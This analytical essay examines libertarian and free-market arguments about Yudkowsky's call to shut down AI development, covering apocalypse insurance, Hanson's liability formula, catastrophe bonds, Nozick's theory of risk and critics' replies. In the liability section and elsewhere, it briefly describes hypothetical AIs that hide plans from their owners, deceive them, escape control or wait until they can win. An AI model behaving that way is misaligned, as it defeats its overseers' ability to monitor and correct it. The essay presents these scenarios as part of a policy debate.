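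The commenter was uneasy for a different reason. At the same prices, anyone whose activities had a one-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year. The commenter accepted that this might be fair, but thought it was "almost cheating" to get such large bills by multiplying tiny probabilities by the value of everything.

### Objections to charging for a risk

Someone has to choose the probability of harm, and many libertarians would not trust an official to do it. One commenter said that a hardline libertarian wants courts to enforce a short list of clearly defined prohibitions, because government power tends to spread. Under apocalypse insurance, lawmakers would penalize people for harm they had not caused but might cause later. An official with that much discretion could make almost any activity too expensive to continue.

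Soares suggested using prediction markets, in which traders bet real money on what will happen, so that no official would have to pick the number. But nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die, so traders have little reason to bid the price high enough to reflect the risk. The commenter thought the scheme might work if most people could accept some method of estimating expected harm as reasonable, but that such a method was far off. For now, Soares's proposal does not seem to overcome the objection.

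Another reader worried that people could use the word "externality" to restrict anything they disliked. A religious majority might forbid homosexuality on the grounds that God could punish the whole city with a hurricane, and an environmentalist might forbid hamburgers because of climate change. Others replied that the right response to a real externality is a charge, such as a carbon tax that would make the hamburger slightly more expensive. They thought the hurricane was different because the two sides disagree about cause and effect, and a free society needs respected courts to settle such disagreements. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't help Soares much, because people also disagree about cause and effect in the case of AI, and a court would have to choose between forecasts of something that has never happened.

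Some people might also refuse any payment. One commenter would accept a 16 percent chance of death for $1 million, but if he already had $50 million, he would not accept it for any amount. A superintelligence endangers everyone at once, so a single refusal would block it. Soares could reply that consent requires this, just as a buyer has to go without if the owner won't sell. But then one person could also stop airliners from flying over his house. To avoid that, libertarians need a rule about which risks people may impose at a fixed price without asking, and Soares did not supply one. Another participant suggested offering something better than money, such as a good chance of living for more than a thousand years. That might persuade some of the rich, though hardly everyone.

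A company could make the payment almost meaningless by promising a share of future wealth instead of cash. Suppose OpenAI planned to keep 10 percent of the universe and give humanity the other 90. It could pay its premium by changing the split to 9 and 91. One percent of the universe is worth far more than $100 billion, so on paper the company would have paid in full, but it would still endanger everyone as much as before. The commenter who raised this also saw a problem with forbidding such payments. A project with a 0.38 percent chance of destroying the world and a 99 percent chance of creating a permanent utopia might never go ahead for lack of cash.

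Soares had partly anticipated the point. He thought developers should be able to pay with some of the value they created, but he also thought the future was "not quite theirs to give." He told the commenter that he was only explaining why it is wrong to let companies run the risk for free, not offering a finished policy. A stronger reply would be that the promised share is worth something only if the company keeps control of its superintelligence, and people want payment because they doubt that it will. Anyone who expects the company to lose control should treat the promise as worthless and turn it down.

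Soares's argument also leaves out a danger that worries many of the same people. Even without attacking anyone, AIs might do every job better than humans and outbid them for land and energy until humans owned nothing. One commenter pointed out that libertarians have no obvious complaint about this, since every step could be a voluntary sale. Another proposed giving each living person a share of the universe in advance. The first commenter doubted that people would keep their shares for long when AIs could talk them into selling.

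### Charging for smaller accidents

The economist Robin Hanson, who is less worried about near-term extinction, proposed discouraging it by making AI owners pay heavily for near misses, which avoids having to put a price on extinction itself. In *Foom Liability*, he guessed that there would be many near misses for every "foom", slang for an AI improving itself so fast that its owners lose control. An AI might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners but lack the skills to do much damage. Owners who had to pay for such incidents would also take more care to avoid the disaster.

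Hanson would hold owners strictly liable, so that they paid for the harm however careful they had been. The law already treats people who use dynamite or keep tigers this way, because it is hard to judge how much care is enough. Owners would need insurance for harms larger than their wealth, and courts would set damages by a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed amount above zero, and F is a multiplier greater than one. N is how many of Hanson's eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs are that the AI improves itself, acts as an agent, handles a wide range of tasks, deliberately deceives people, changes greatly in its values, fights its owners for control or steals from others, and that its owners monitor it negligently. Hanson left the values of M and F open to debate. If M is $1 million, F is 3 and an AI does $10 million of harm, the owner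 owes $11 million when none of the signs contributed, $891 million when four did, and about $72 billion when all eight did.

This largely avoids having officials price imaginary harms, because a court would have an actual injury to assess. Hanson quoted Yudkowsky as saying that if the rule applied worldwide, "I could see it actually helping."

In the comments on a LessWrong post also called *Foom Liability*, a critic objected that liability is for harms and a near miss harms nobody. A defender answered that Hanson meant accidents that do hurt someone but fall short of extinction. For example, a company that lets its AI send unmonitored email might be liable for a fraud, and the same carelessness could help an AI start a pandemic. Hanson confirmed that someone must have been hurt.

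The plan still depends on the smaller accidents happening first. Yudkowsky thinks humanity may not survive its first real failure with a superintelligence. If an AI waits until it is strong enough to win, the earlier accidents will all involve weaker systems, and owners could learn to prevent those accidents without learning to control the stronger AI.

The LessWrong post *Foom Liability* supports the idea. It calls for the most ambitious laboratories to carry insurance for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, and guesses that this would provide about a tenth of the ideal incentive. Its main concern is overconfident laboratories. Their insurers might see a 5 percent chance of a minor war where the post sees a 5 percent chance of everyone dying, and the fear of paying for the war could be enough to make the laboratories careful.

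Even assuming an international agreement, the author gave a 55 percent chance to a ban that startups would evade and a 20 percent chance to no real effect. The hoped-for outcome, a delay of a year or two with more safety research, got 10 percent. Without an agreement, some countries would license insurers that could never pay claims. A liability rule would therefore need much of the same cooperation between governments as a shutdown, although it does not call for bombing.

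American legal writers have reached similar ideas from existing law. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* considers an AI that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance, so the company would then have no financial reason to care whether the AI killed more. The article recommends punitive damages, which courts add to the cost of the harm to deter it. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also recommends them for uninsurable catastrophes, along with strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for certain uses. Judges might resist multiples as high as Hanson's, which reach 6,561 with F at 3, because courts have been reluctant to award punitive damages at a high multiple of the actual loss, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI.

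A newer proposal, from AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), is to create catastrophe bonds for AI, modeled on the ones that cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would keep it in safe assets, and the AI developer would pay them yearly interest. If a defined disaster happened, the money would go toward the damage and the investors would lose it. The trigger could be a court judgment, a measurable event such as an AI gaining access to resources it should not have, or industry-wide losses reaching a set total. Developers with better safety ratings would pay less interest.

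The article assumes that investors would expect to lose an average of 2 percent of the fund a year and would demand another four to six times that for taking on such an uncertain risk. Developers would then pay 10 to 14 percent of the fund each year. Five laboratories paying about $10 million each a year could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million, which might grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

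That is very little compared with the danger Soares had in mind. The larger starting fund, $500 million, is about half a percent of one year's apocalypse insurance at the lowest probability in the table. Ten million dollars a year is also a weak incentive for laboratories that, by the same article's account, already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. AI Frontiers rightly notes that the bonds would be informative if investors refused to buy them at plausible prices. But investors have the same reason as Alice's insurer to ignore extinction, so regulators could learn from a successful sale only about disasters that leave someone alive to collect.

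### Stopping the neighbor with the poison

A developer might refuse both to pay and to stop. One commenter on Soares's essay therefore offered a different libertarian argument, based on self-defense. If someone swings a fist at you, you may grab his arm before the punch lands. The commenter extended this to a neighbor, Bob. You overhear him planning to kill you, see a container of strychnine arrive at his house, and find your daily schedule in his diary. At some point any reasonable person would be sure that Bob meant to kill you, and you could use force before he got near your food.

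In the next case, Bob sets up dynamite on his own land beside your house, with a fuse and a barrier to shield his own home. He insists that he only wants it because it would look cool, but you don't believe him. The commenter thought you could step in before he lit the fuse. The commenter then considered a case without malice, in which Bob builds a nuclear reactor at home for research but has far too much faith in his own precautions. The commenter thought you might be entitled to stop him even then, if a reasonable person would be confident that he was likely to do you serious harm. Bob could avoid this by publishing his safety plans and letting inspectors in. If he refused, his neighbors could fairly take the refusal as evidence against him.

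This version doesn't require putting a price on anything, but it does require a much greater danger. A 0.38 percent chance of death would not normally justify breaking into a neighbor's house, but near-certainty like Yudkowsky's would if other reasonable people shared it. The commenter advised winning over third parties before using force, and concluded that persuasion was the only real option for now because so few people agreed about AI.

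Nozick considered the same problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he asked how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the act itself counts as a violation. He could not find a principled answer. One possibility is a limit on expected harm, the probability of harm multiplied by its size. But believers in natural rights hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the limit could not be higher than a penny. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone reaches that limit, so hardly anyone could legally drive to work.

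Nozick considered three ways to treat a risky act: forbid it, allow it if the person who does it compensates anyone he actually harms, or allow it if he pays everyone he exposes to the risk. He thought that if money cannot compensate the dead, paying everyone exposed might be the next best option, though he expected this to be "enormously cumbersome." Soares proposed essentially the same scheme, apocalypse insurance, half a century later.

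Nozick also gave a reason to forbid some acts even when the victims would receive full compensation. If a man told you that he might break your arm next month, and that he would give you $2,000 if he did, you would probably spend the month afraid. If he then broke someone else's arm, you would get nothing for your fear. Nozick concluded that the public has a legitimate interest in banning acts that frighten people in this way. By that reasoning, a government might have grounds to act against AI developers before they hurt anyone, if people really were afraid.

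Nozick held that people who ban a risky activity sometimes owe compensation to those they stop. His example was an epileptic who might drive all his life without an accident. Almost everyone drives, and being barred from driving is a serious disadvantage, so the people made safer by the ban should compensate him. But you owe nothing to a man you stop from playing Russian roulette on you, and residents owe nothing to a factory owner who wants to use a very dangerous process. An AI company with other profitable products looks most like the factory owner, so on Nozick's principles a state could probably halt a sufficiently dangerous training run without compensating the company, though he never said how dangerous it would have to be.

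Stricter libertarians think he conceded too much. Warren quotes the economist Murray Rothbard, who wanted private agencies to replace the state. Rothbard warned that once people may use force against merely risky activities, "the sky is the limit." Warren defends a similar position by distinguishing between starting an aggressive act and only making one more likely. On this view, you may use force against an armed robber who tries to enter your house, but not against a group of known robbers who meet for pizza, even if their meeting makes a robbery more probable.

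Rothbard held that a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" before anyone may answer it with force. His follower Walter Block argued that neither planes overhead nor nuclear power stations violate anybody's rights, which directly conflicts with Soares's example of billing for air travel. Soares was therefore wrong to say that libertarians could accept his argument without compromising their ideals "even one iota," because although some could, a follower of Rothbard would have to compromise a good deal.

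The strict view also has difficulty with risk. Warren admits in a footnote that a rule about aggressive acts would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments, and a training run that might kill everyone is a dangerous science experiment. Most people think the police may stop a drunk driver before he hits someone. If a theory of rights cannot explain why, it is a weak basis for telling the police to leave AI developers alone.

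### Who may die in a strike

The op-ed asked for airstrikes on foreign data centers. A country's refusal to join the treaty may matter less to a libertarian than to an international lawyer. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick remarked that a nation, unlike a person, contains individuals whom outsiders might legitimately protect. A government therefore can't claim quite the immunity that a peaceful individual has, but the question of whom the airstrikes would kill is harder.

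Some of the workers would be what Nozick called innocent threats. In his example, someone throws a man down a well while you are standing at the bottom. The man has done nothing wrong, but he will crush you unless you disintegrate him with a ray gun. Nozick thought a ban on aggression did not rule out defensive force against such a person, although he did not work out the limits in detail. A technician who keeps the chips running and does not know they could kill anyone is in roughly the same position as the falling man.

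Nozick sketched an upper limit on the force that may be used against a person who does harm. The limit is f(H) + r × H, where H is the harm, r is the person's responsibility for it, from 0 to 1, and f(H) is at least as large as H. For an innocent technician r is 0, but the limit is still at least as great as the harm he would help to cause. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, so this rule would permit almost any conventional strike on the people running the machines.

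Nozick's other requirement, that defenders use no more force than necessary, would restrain the allies more. They would have no right to kill the staff if they could stop the training run by cutting off the electricity, or could warn the staff to leave before the bombs fell.

The families who live next to the data center have no part in running it. Nozick called people in their position innocent shields. His example was an aggressor who straps innocent people to the front of his tanks. He asked whether you may fire at the tanks, and whether the people strapped to them may shoot back at you. If they may, the country that hosts the data center could shoot down the bombers to protect its residents, and both sides would be fighting in self-defense. Nozick wrote that he would "tiptoe around these incredibly difficult issues," but admitted that anyone who puts nonaggression at the center of morality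 must eventually settle them.

People who died in a nuclear reprisal would not even be shields, because they might live thousands of miles from the data center and the allies would not need to harm them to destroy it. Self-defense against the developers gives the allies no right to sacrifice these people. To accept the risk of reprisal on their behalf, a believer in natural rights would still need the catastrophe exception that Soares had hoped to avoid.

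## The free-market case against the demand

A libertarian can accept an exception for catastrophes and still reject the shutdown. Free-market writers have argued that nobody has shown the catastrophe is coming, that a worldwide ban would itself be a disaster, and that governments would keep whatever powers it gave them. Answering one of these arguments may not answer the others. For example, proof that superintelligence is dangerous would not make worldwide enforcement any safer to live under.

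Few of these writers responded only to the op-ed. Matt Parlmer, the founder of a machine-tool firm, attacked Yudkowsky directly on Twitter. According to BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023), he called Yudkowsky and his allies "out of their depth" and warned that a shutdown would deprive sick people of possible medical breakthroughs. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, linked to the op-ed in a general essay against AI restrictions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, discussed the op-ed in one sentence of a study of global AI controls. Reason reviewed the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, which repeats the demand. The economist Tyler Cowen and the policy writer Dean Ball have written about AI more broadly.

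### Doubts about the danger

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error." He argued that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution prepared them for it, whereas AI is code that people build, own and control. He thought it no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also asked believers what their testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near.

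The toaster comparison misses Yudkowsky's claim, which does not require an AI to be alive or to hate anyone. A chess program is not alive and still beats nearly everyone who plays it. In margin notes on the essay, the critic Alan Jacobs objected that Andreessen promised every child an AI tutor of infinite patience and compassion, but insisted a few pages later that AI wants nothing. Jacobs saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thought Andreessen had called his opponents a cult instead of answering them.

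The request for a test is harder to dismiss, because the op-ed named no threshold at which training becomes dangerous. Researchers can test part of the argument, such as whether a trained system pursues aims its makers did not choose, but not whether such a system would kill everyone, because if Yudkowsky is right, nobody would survive the experiment. That is a good reason to accept indirect evidence, but it does not settle how much should be required for a ban. Some skeptics are willing to bet money on their doubts. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, has a bet with Yudkowsky that the world will not end by 2030.

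Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes the case more carefully. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. The reviewer objected that this builds the conclusion into the definition, because any sufficiently intelligent system then shapes the world by definition. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without clearing it. The reviewer argued that language models only predict the next element in a sequence. Companies build "agents" from them, but according to the reviewer, the parts that set goals and plan "rely on traditional, interpretable techniques," so people design the steering and can understand it.

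The distinction between predicting and steering is sound, but the description of the technology is wrong. Developers train the models themselves to plan and carry out long tasks by rewarding them when they succeed, and the software around a model may do little more than give it tools and let it continue. So steering, like prediction, comes largely from training, and nobody writes it by hand. Companies are also deliberately building systems that steer, because customers will pay for them, so the definition matters less.

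The reviewer's next example was the market. Prices carry information about future scarcity and move resources to where people value them most. Nobody designed this system or fully understands it, yet it has made people rich and has not killed them. Farmers likewise grew food for thousands of years without knowing any biochemistry. The reviewer concluded that Yudkowsky and Soares confuse incomplete understanding with lack of control. But markets serve human wants because humans do the buying. They have served animals much less well, and they also serve people badly when a factory can release lead dust into a neighbor's air. A farmer who misunderstands his crop can also try again next year, while Yudkowsky thinks humanity will not get a second try with AI.

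The reviewer also doubted that a superintelligence could control the world. Some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that nothing can predict them faster than they run. If economies and ecosystems are like this, an AI would face much of the uncertainty that makes human plans fail. That is a good reason to doubt that an AI could foresee everything, but it would only need to do better than the people opposing it, who face the same uncertainty. Humans have driven many species extinct without being able to predict an ecosystem. If the reviewer is right about unpredictability, an AI is more likely to blunder before it is strong enough to win, and Hanson's plan to charge for near misses depends on such blunders.

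The reviewer accused the book of offering thought experiments instead of evidence, but replied mostly with comparisons and offered no experiments or forecasts. Many libertarians consider that enough because they think whoever proposes to use force has to justify it, so the AI companies may carry on if neither side can prove its case. Soares would put the burden of proof on the companies, since they are imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it. While the evidence remains this indirect, a libertarian's answer may depend mostly on who he thinks has that burden.

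### What a ban could cost

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) asked whether global controls were practical and whether they might create even bigger existential risks. He prefers to start from "permissionless innovation," which lets people develop new technology without asking a regulator first. He wrongly described the op-ed as suggesting that governments might use nuclear weapons on data centers. Andreessen made a similar mistake when he listed nuclear strikes on unregulated AI among the things believers want. Yudkowsky had rejected that reading on March 31, more than two months before either work appeared.

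Thierer spent much more of the study on the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that some future technology may make the destruction of civilization likely unless governments become much better at policing and cooperation. Thierer listed five controls that Bostrom had proposed for such technologies:

1. Keep dangerous information from spreading.
2. Restrict access to the materials, instruments and infrastructure that a project needs.
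3. Deter would-be wrongdoers by making it more likely that they get caught.
4. Be more careful and do more work on assessing risks.
5. Set up surveillance and enforcement that can stop an attempt at destruction.

Thierer saw some merit in restricting materials, deterring wrongdoers and assessing risks, at least for killer robots. His main objection was to worldwide surveillance. Good and bad robots depend on largely the same science, so inspectors would have to watch scientists continuously and judge every possible use of their work. Researchers afraid of losing trade secrets or angering an official might drop useful projects. Thierer quoted an analyst's warning that "[g]lobal totalitarianism is its own existential risk," and cited Robin Hanson's criticism that Bostrom had given such drawbacks too little weight.

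He also argued that the surveillance would not work, because no international body could persuade every government to open all its laboratories and rogue states would cheat. Such a system could oppress citizens without protecting them, since a government could search every law-abiding laboratory and still miss a secret one.

The objection applies better to Bostrom's surveillance than to the op-ed, in which Yudkowsky asked states to track chips and close large clusters. Thierer replied to such proposals that computing power is easy to obtain, has endless lawful uses, and already allows some AI research on home computers. That is true of AI research in general, but Yudkowsky wanted to stop large training runs, which are much easier to find than a scientist with a laptop, at least until better methods make large clusters unnecessary.

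The 2025 book goes further. According to Reason, it would forbid anyone to own more than eight state-of-the-art GPUs without oversight and would make AI research a crime. A single AI server holds about eight GPUs, so the rule would affect universities and small firms as well as the giant laboratories. Enforcing such a law would require the state to watch scientists. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that their measures "won't make much of a difference in most people's daily lives." Reason's reviewer called this "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and expected a world permanently prepared for war.

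A ban would also delay whatever good AI might do. In a newspaper column about progress in general, Cowen considered an advance whose benefits were three times as large as its harms. The net gain would be very large, but so would the harms, including cyberattacks and lost jobs. A society can reasonably accept such an advance because the gains leave it better able to repair the damage. This reasoning does not apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to enjoy the gains.

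Suppose that AI would lead to treatments that saved a million lives a year, and that a ban delayed them by 20 years. The delay would kill 20 million people, as many as the expected deaths from a one-in-400 chance that all eight billion people die. By this rough calculation, the ban would save lives on balance if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point, leaving aside its other harms. Yudkowsky's possible exemption for AI trained only on biology would preserve some of the medical benefit.

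People who hope for more from medicine would count a much larger loss. One commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* cited the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey, who thought AI was already hastening the day when medicine extends lives faster than people age. About 60 million people die every year. If AI would otherwise have prevented all those deaths, a 20-year delay would result in 1.2 billion deaths, equal to the expected deaths from a 15 percent chance of extinction. Few people expect that much from medicine soon, but anyone who believes superintelligence could kill everyone should also take seriously the possibility that it might cure diseases.

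Enforcement could also kill people. Thierer worried that groups of countries would secretly attack AI facilities, as the Stuxnet computer virus was used against Iran's nuclear program. Security experts widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. It disabled uranium-enrichment equipment but also infected computers outside Iran, and Thierer doubted that it achieved much in the long run, since inspectors reportedly found near-weapons-grade material in Iran in early 2023. He feared that sabotage of AI projects would escalate, and wrote that preemptive military action could be as risky as doing nothing.

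That depends on how dangerous it is to do nothing. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum also thought that if the major powers agreed to such a treaty, smaller countries would probably shut down their data centers before anyone attacked. This is plausible for a small country, but less reassuring about a nuclear power that refuses to join, which is the case Yudkowsky used to show how far he would go.

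Thierer also quoted a 2022 column in which Cowen argued that China, Russia and other rivals had no plans to stop developing new technologies, so the United States had no real choice but to try to stay ahead. This is a strong objection to the United States stopping alone, but the op-ed did not propose that as a lasting policy. The objection also depends on there being some safety in leading the race, and there would be none if Yudkowsky is right that the winner's own AI would kill the winner too.

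Thierer still accepted some precautions. He wrote that restrictions are easiest to justify when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or a direct threat to life. He also allowed that countries might have to act alone against a clear and immediate threat to national security. So he too makes an exception for catastrophes. Extinction is as catastrophic and irreversible as a harm can be, so he and Yudkowsky disagree largely about whether it is probable and close enough to act on.

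### Russell's failed forecast

Thierer ended with a warning from the early Cold War. In a March 1951 essay in The Atlantic, the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that humanity would die out before the end of the century unless the world united under one government with a monopoly of major weapons. No such government emerged, and humanity survived. Thierer thought people who called for global control of AI were repeating Russell's mistake.

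Russell's prediction was a little less stark than this summary suggests. UnHerd, which dates the essay to 1950, notes that he also named a third possible outcome, a return to barbarism, and allowed for something unforeseeable. He was still wrong about the three outcomes he named. The example is useful because he was brilliant and confident, and thought he had found the only cure.

Russell's other proposals are a closer parallel to the op-ed. Perkins (1994) explains that in the first years after the Second World War, Russell hoped the United States could use its nuclear monopoly to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted a world government or international control of atomic energy. Yudkowsky likewise proposes threatening force against a country that has not agreed, in the hope that nobody will have to carry out the threat. If the United States had made Russell's threat and the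 Soviets had refused, it might have fought a terrible war to prevent a catastrophe that did not happen.

But governments did act to limit nuclear weapons. According to The Spectator (1947), Russell thought that international inspection might prevent countries from making atomic bombs in peacetime, but that only a world government could prevent it in wartime. Governments later adopted a limited form of inspection through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Thierer himself reported that the number of warheads fell from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000, and he gave international efforts some of the credit. He added that the enormous cost of making such weapons might also explain the restraint, and that code would not have the same cost. But training a frontier model requires a great deal of expensive hardware, so the contrast is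 weaker for the systems Yudkowsky wants to stop.

Luck may also have mattered. According to UnHerd, a Soviet warning system reported an American attack in 1983, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, recognized the false alarm. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe had been 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 50 years would have been about 60 percent. Humanity could therefore have faced a two-in-five risk of disaster and still reached the year 2000 without one. Russell's failed prediction is good evidence against his near-certainty, and it should worry anyone as confident as Yudkowsky. It is much weaker evidence that the nuclear danger was small, and it is little guide to the size of a different danger.

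Nuclear restraint also relied on leaders' fear that a nuclear attack would bring one in return. AI developers who believe their system is safe have no comparable reason to hold back, so deterrence between countries might not prevent the accident that Yudkowsky fears.

### Powers that outlast the emergency

Officials might keep even a justified ban in place for bad reasons. The op-ed gave no test for lifting it, so they would have to decide when someone had learned to make superintelligence safe. An official who wrongly approved a training run could help kill everyone, but if the official wrongly refused, the mistake would probably never be proven. Even honest officials would therefore have good reason to keep the ban indefinitely, and less honest ones could use a worldwide register of advanced chips and the authority to strike foreign data centers for other purposes.

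Andreessen made a related argument about social media. He accepted that every platform will forbid some speech, but wrote that "the slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability." He argued that once rules exist against even the worst content, government agencies and pressure groups demand wider ones. He applied this to restrictions on what AI may say, not to limits on training. It applies only partly to training limits, because a ceiling on computing power is easier to define than hate speech. But a government could still lower the ceiling for reasons unrelated to extinction.

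Jacobs replied in his notes that the possibility of abuse does not rule out proper use, "else we could have no laws at all." The marijuana ban that Yudkowsky criticizes lasted for decades. But when American officials proposed government backdoors into encrypted systems in the 1990s, a plan Thierer compared to Bostrom's surveillance, critics successfully resisted a general requirement. A slide into ever greater state control is not inevitable if people can reverse it, though doing so may take a long fight.

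In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Andreessen complained that pandemic rules stayed in force after the science had changed, and the interviewer mentioned social-distancing stickers still up in shops. The example is weak because Andreessen's claims about masks are disputed and governments did eventually lift most of their pandemic restrictions. But the public can see some signs that a pandemic is ending, such as emptier hospitals, while nobody has agreed on a comparable sign for superintelligence.

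Andreessen also asked who would profit from the rules. He applied an economic theory named after the "Baptists and bootleggers" who both favored Prohibition, the Baptists because they thought alcohol was evil and the bootleggers because they sold it illegally. In his version, the Baptists are sincere believers in AI risk, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to protect them from new competitors. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and his example was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers had wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail," but according to Andreessen the same banks became much larger.

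The theory is a stronger objection to licensing than to the op-ed's shutdown, which would close the leading companies' clusters along with everyone else's. OpenAI would gain little from that, but it might gain a great deal from a weaker law that banned new training runs while letting companies sell the models they already had. A legislature could easily pass the weaker law under the op-ed's slogan, so supporters of the shutdown have reason to take the warning seriously.

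Andreessen has a self-interest too, since his firm invests in technology companies that strict rules could ruin. The Stratechery interviewer said he was generally wary of interviewing venture capitalists because they tend to promote their own investments. Neither side's interests are evidence of whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

### Accepting a limited role for the state

Dean Ball shares most of these worries but still wants some regulation. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026), he calls himself a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy and says he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation," including pauses and bans. He doubts that AI will kill everyone. He makes an exception for catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI, such as cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants, and he expects biological weapons to become a similar problem soon.

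Ball argues that protecting the country is one of the main reasons to have a state. He also thinks companies have too little incentive to prevent the worst harms. If a criminal used a model from Anthropic, which he valued at $800 billion, to do $5 trillion of damage, a lawsuit could recover at most 16 percent of the loss from the company. This is Soares's externality argument applied to a disaster whose survivors could sue.

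His other reason is strategic. He expects national security agencies to try to control advanced AI once they understand what it can do, and to keep it for themselves and the people they favor. He calls this "the ultimate dystopia to avoid" and sees an early example in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He thinks libertarians who deny that AI poses any catastrophic risk will only briefly delay state involvement, and would do better to help define the state's role while it can still be narrow. He favors private institutions that would stand between the government and the laboratories, and he quotes Cowen's call for "sustainable methods of perpetual interference" that give governments some control, "but not too much control."

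This proposal accepts from the start the argument that such powers will last. A modest permanent system might be safer than an enormous one that is meant to be temporary but never ends. But it is unclear why agencies with the ambitions Ball describes would respect a private body's independence. One commenter worried that even a light official review of new models could become full control under a later president.

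Ball's reasons also apply beyond human misuse. A company has no more incentive to insure the world against its own AI than against a criminal, and defending the country would be just as much the state's job if the attacker were a machine. Ball treats the two cases differently because he doubts the danger from AI itself. When a reader asked him why, given the warnings from leading AI researchers, his only defense was that he cannot prove a negative.

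Yudkowsky could add that the op-ed's ban would forbid the state monopoly Ball fears, because it exempted neither governments nor militaries. Ball can reasonably reply that the governments enforcing the ban would include those with the strongest interest in breaking it. He expects security agencies to want advanced AI more as they learn what it can do.

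## How rationalist readers judged the demand

Rationalists had read Yudkowsky's warnings for years, and many believed at least part of them, whereas many of his free-market critics doubted that AI would kill anyone. Rationalists discussed the op-ed on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism Forum, the website of an overlapping movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. People there who shared much of his fear still disagreed about the ban.

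### Yudkowsky's conclusion without his certainty

In an April 2023 essay about the op-ed, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely, wrote that for someone with Yudkowsky's beliefs about the danger, a worldwide ban was "the only known sane proposal there is to be made." He shared most of Yudkowsky's worries but was less confident. Much of his hope rested on dangerous systems being harder to build than people expected. If they came soon, he had trouble imagining a good outcome.

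Mowshowitz favored worldwide limits on the size of training runs, enforced through international agreements. He did not think this was humanity's only chance, however, and would sacrifice less for it than Yudkowsky would. He also expected the limits to require less sacrifice, because he thought countries could probably enforce them without bombing anything or building a police state, and that China might well agree out of self-interest. He gave few details to justify this optimism, but his support for the limits depends a good deal on it, because someone who is unsure about the danger has less reason to accept a ban that requires large sacrifices.

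He would have made the same central request but left out the two most quoted sentences, presumably the ones about airstrikes and nuclear exchange. He admitted that this would have made the article less stark, and that its boldness might have been why it was mentioned at the White House. Leaving them out would also have broken Yudkowsky's rule that anyone who proposes a law should admit that it is backed by force.

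The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was spending that year at OpenAI, working on the theory of AI safety. He was further from Yudkowsky's view than Mowshowitz was, but found it easier to understand than the six-month pause. Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023), asked the signers of the pause letter four questions:

1. Would the same reasoning have stopped the printing press, radio or the internet?
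2. Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
3. How would anyone know that it was safe to resume?
4. How could people who had just been mocking GPT as unimpressive now call it a danger to humanity?

He thought Yudkowsky's followers could answer all four. By his account, their answer to the third was that work could resume once people understood their AIs well enough to explain mathematically why the AIs would do nothing bad. That would supply the test the op-ed lacks, but it is so demanding that a ban might never end.

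Aaronson had doubts about the danger. He wrote that the story leading from the next training run to the death of his children had "a few too many gaps," and that he could just as easily imagine the next model saving the world. One major tragedy caused by an AI might persuade him to support a pause, but that standard is reasonable only if people survive the first disaster.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the op-ed, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, worried that Yudkowsky's estimate was far from that of most experts. The commenter thought that people who know they are outliers should avoid extreme actions, however sure they feel, because otherwise one very confident expert could do great harm. They were much less troubled by an outlier who only advises governments, since governments also hear from more typical experts. On this view,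 it was reasonable for Yudkowsky to publish the op-ed and would be reasonable for a president not to act on it alone.

### Asking for everything at once

One LessWrong reader praised the op-ed for spelling out "exactly how huge an ask is actually needed." The reader had seen people elsewhere dismiss the pause letter as a trick by companies losing the AI race. Yudkowsky's demand was harder to dismiss that way because it would stop those companies too.

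The same reader suggested another letter, in which companies and governments would promise to stop if enough of the others did. Signers would give up nothing until enough others joined, so the promise could help with the collective action problem Yudkowsky described. Somebody would still have to check that the signers kept their word.

Another LessWrong reader, who thought people worried about AI had left the public and its leaders uninformed for years, welcomed the op-ed as honest. A second commenter replied that this was too strong because, for example, Barack Obama had discussed a book about superintelligence with a magazine in 2016 and Elon Musk had warned American governors about AI in 2017. But the commenter agreed that many rationalists and effective altruists had deliberately tried to keep AI from becoming a major political issue.

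Some readers feared the op-ed would do harm. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that the ban would fail and that asking for it would alienate people who cared about safety but also wanted to use AI to improve the world. A day later, after Jeff Bezos started following Yudkowsky on Twitter, the same commenter thought the article might attract far more money for safety research.

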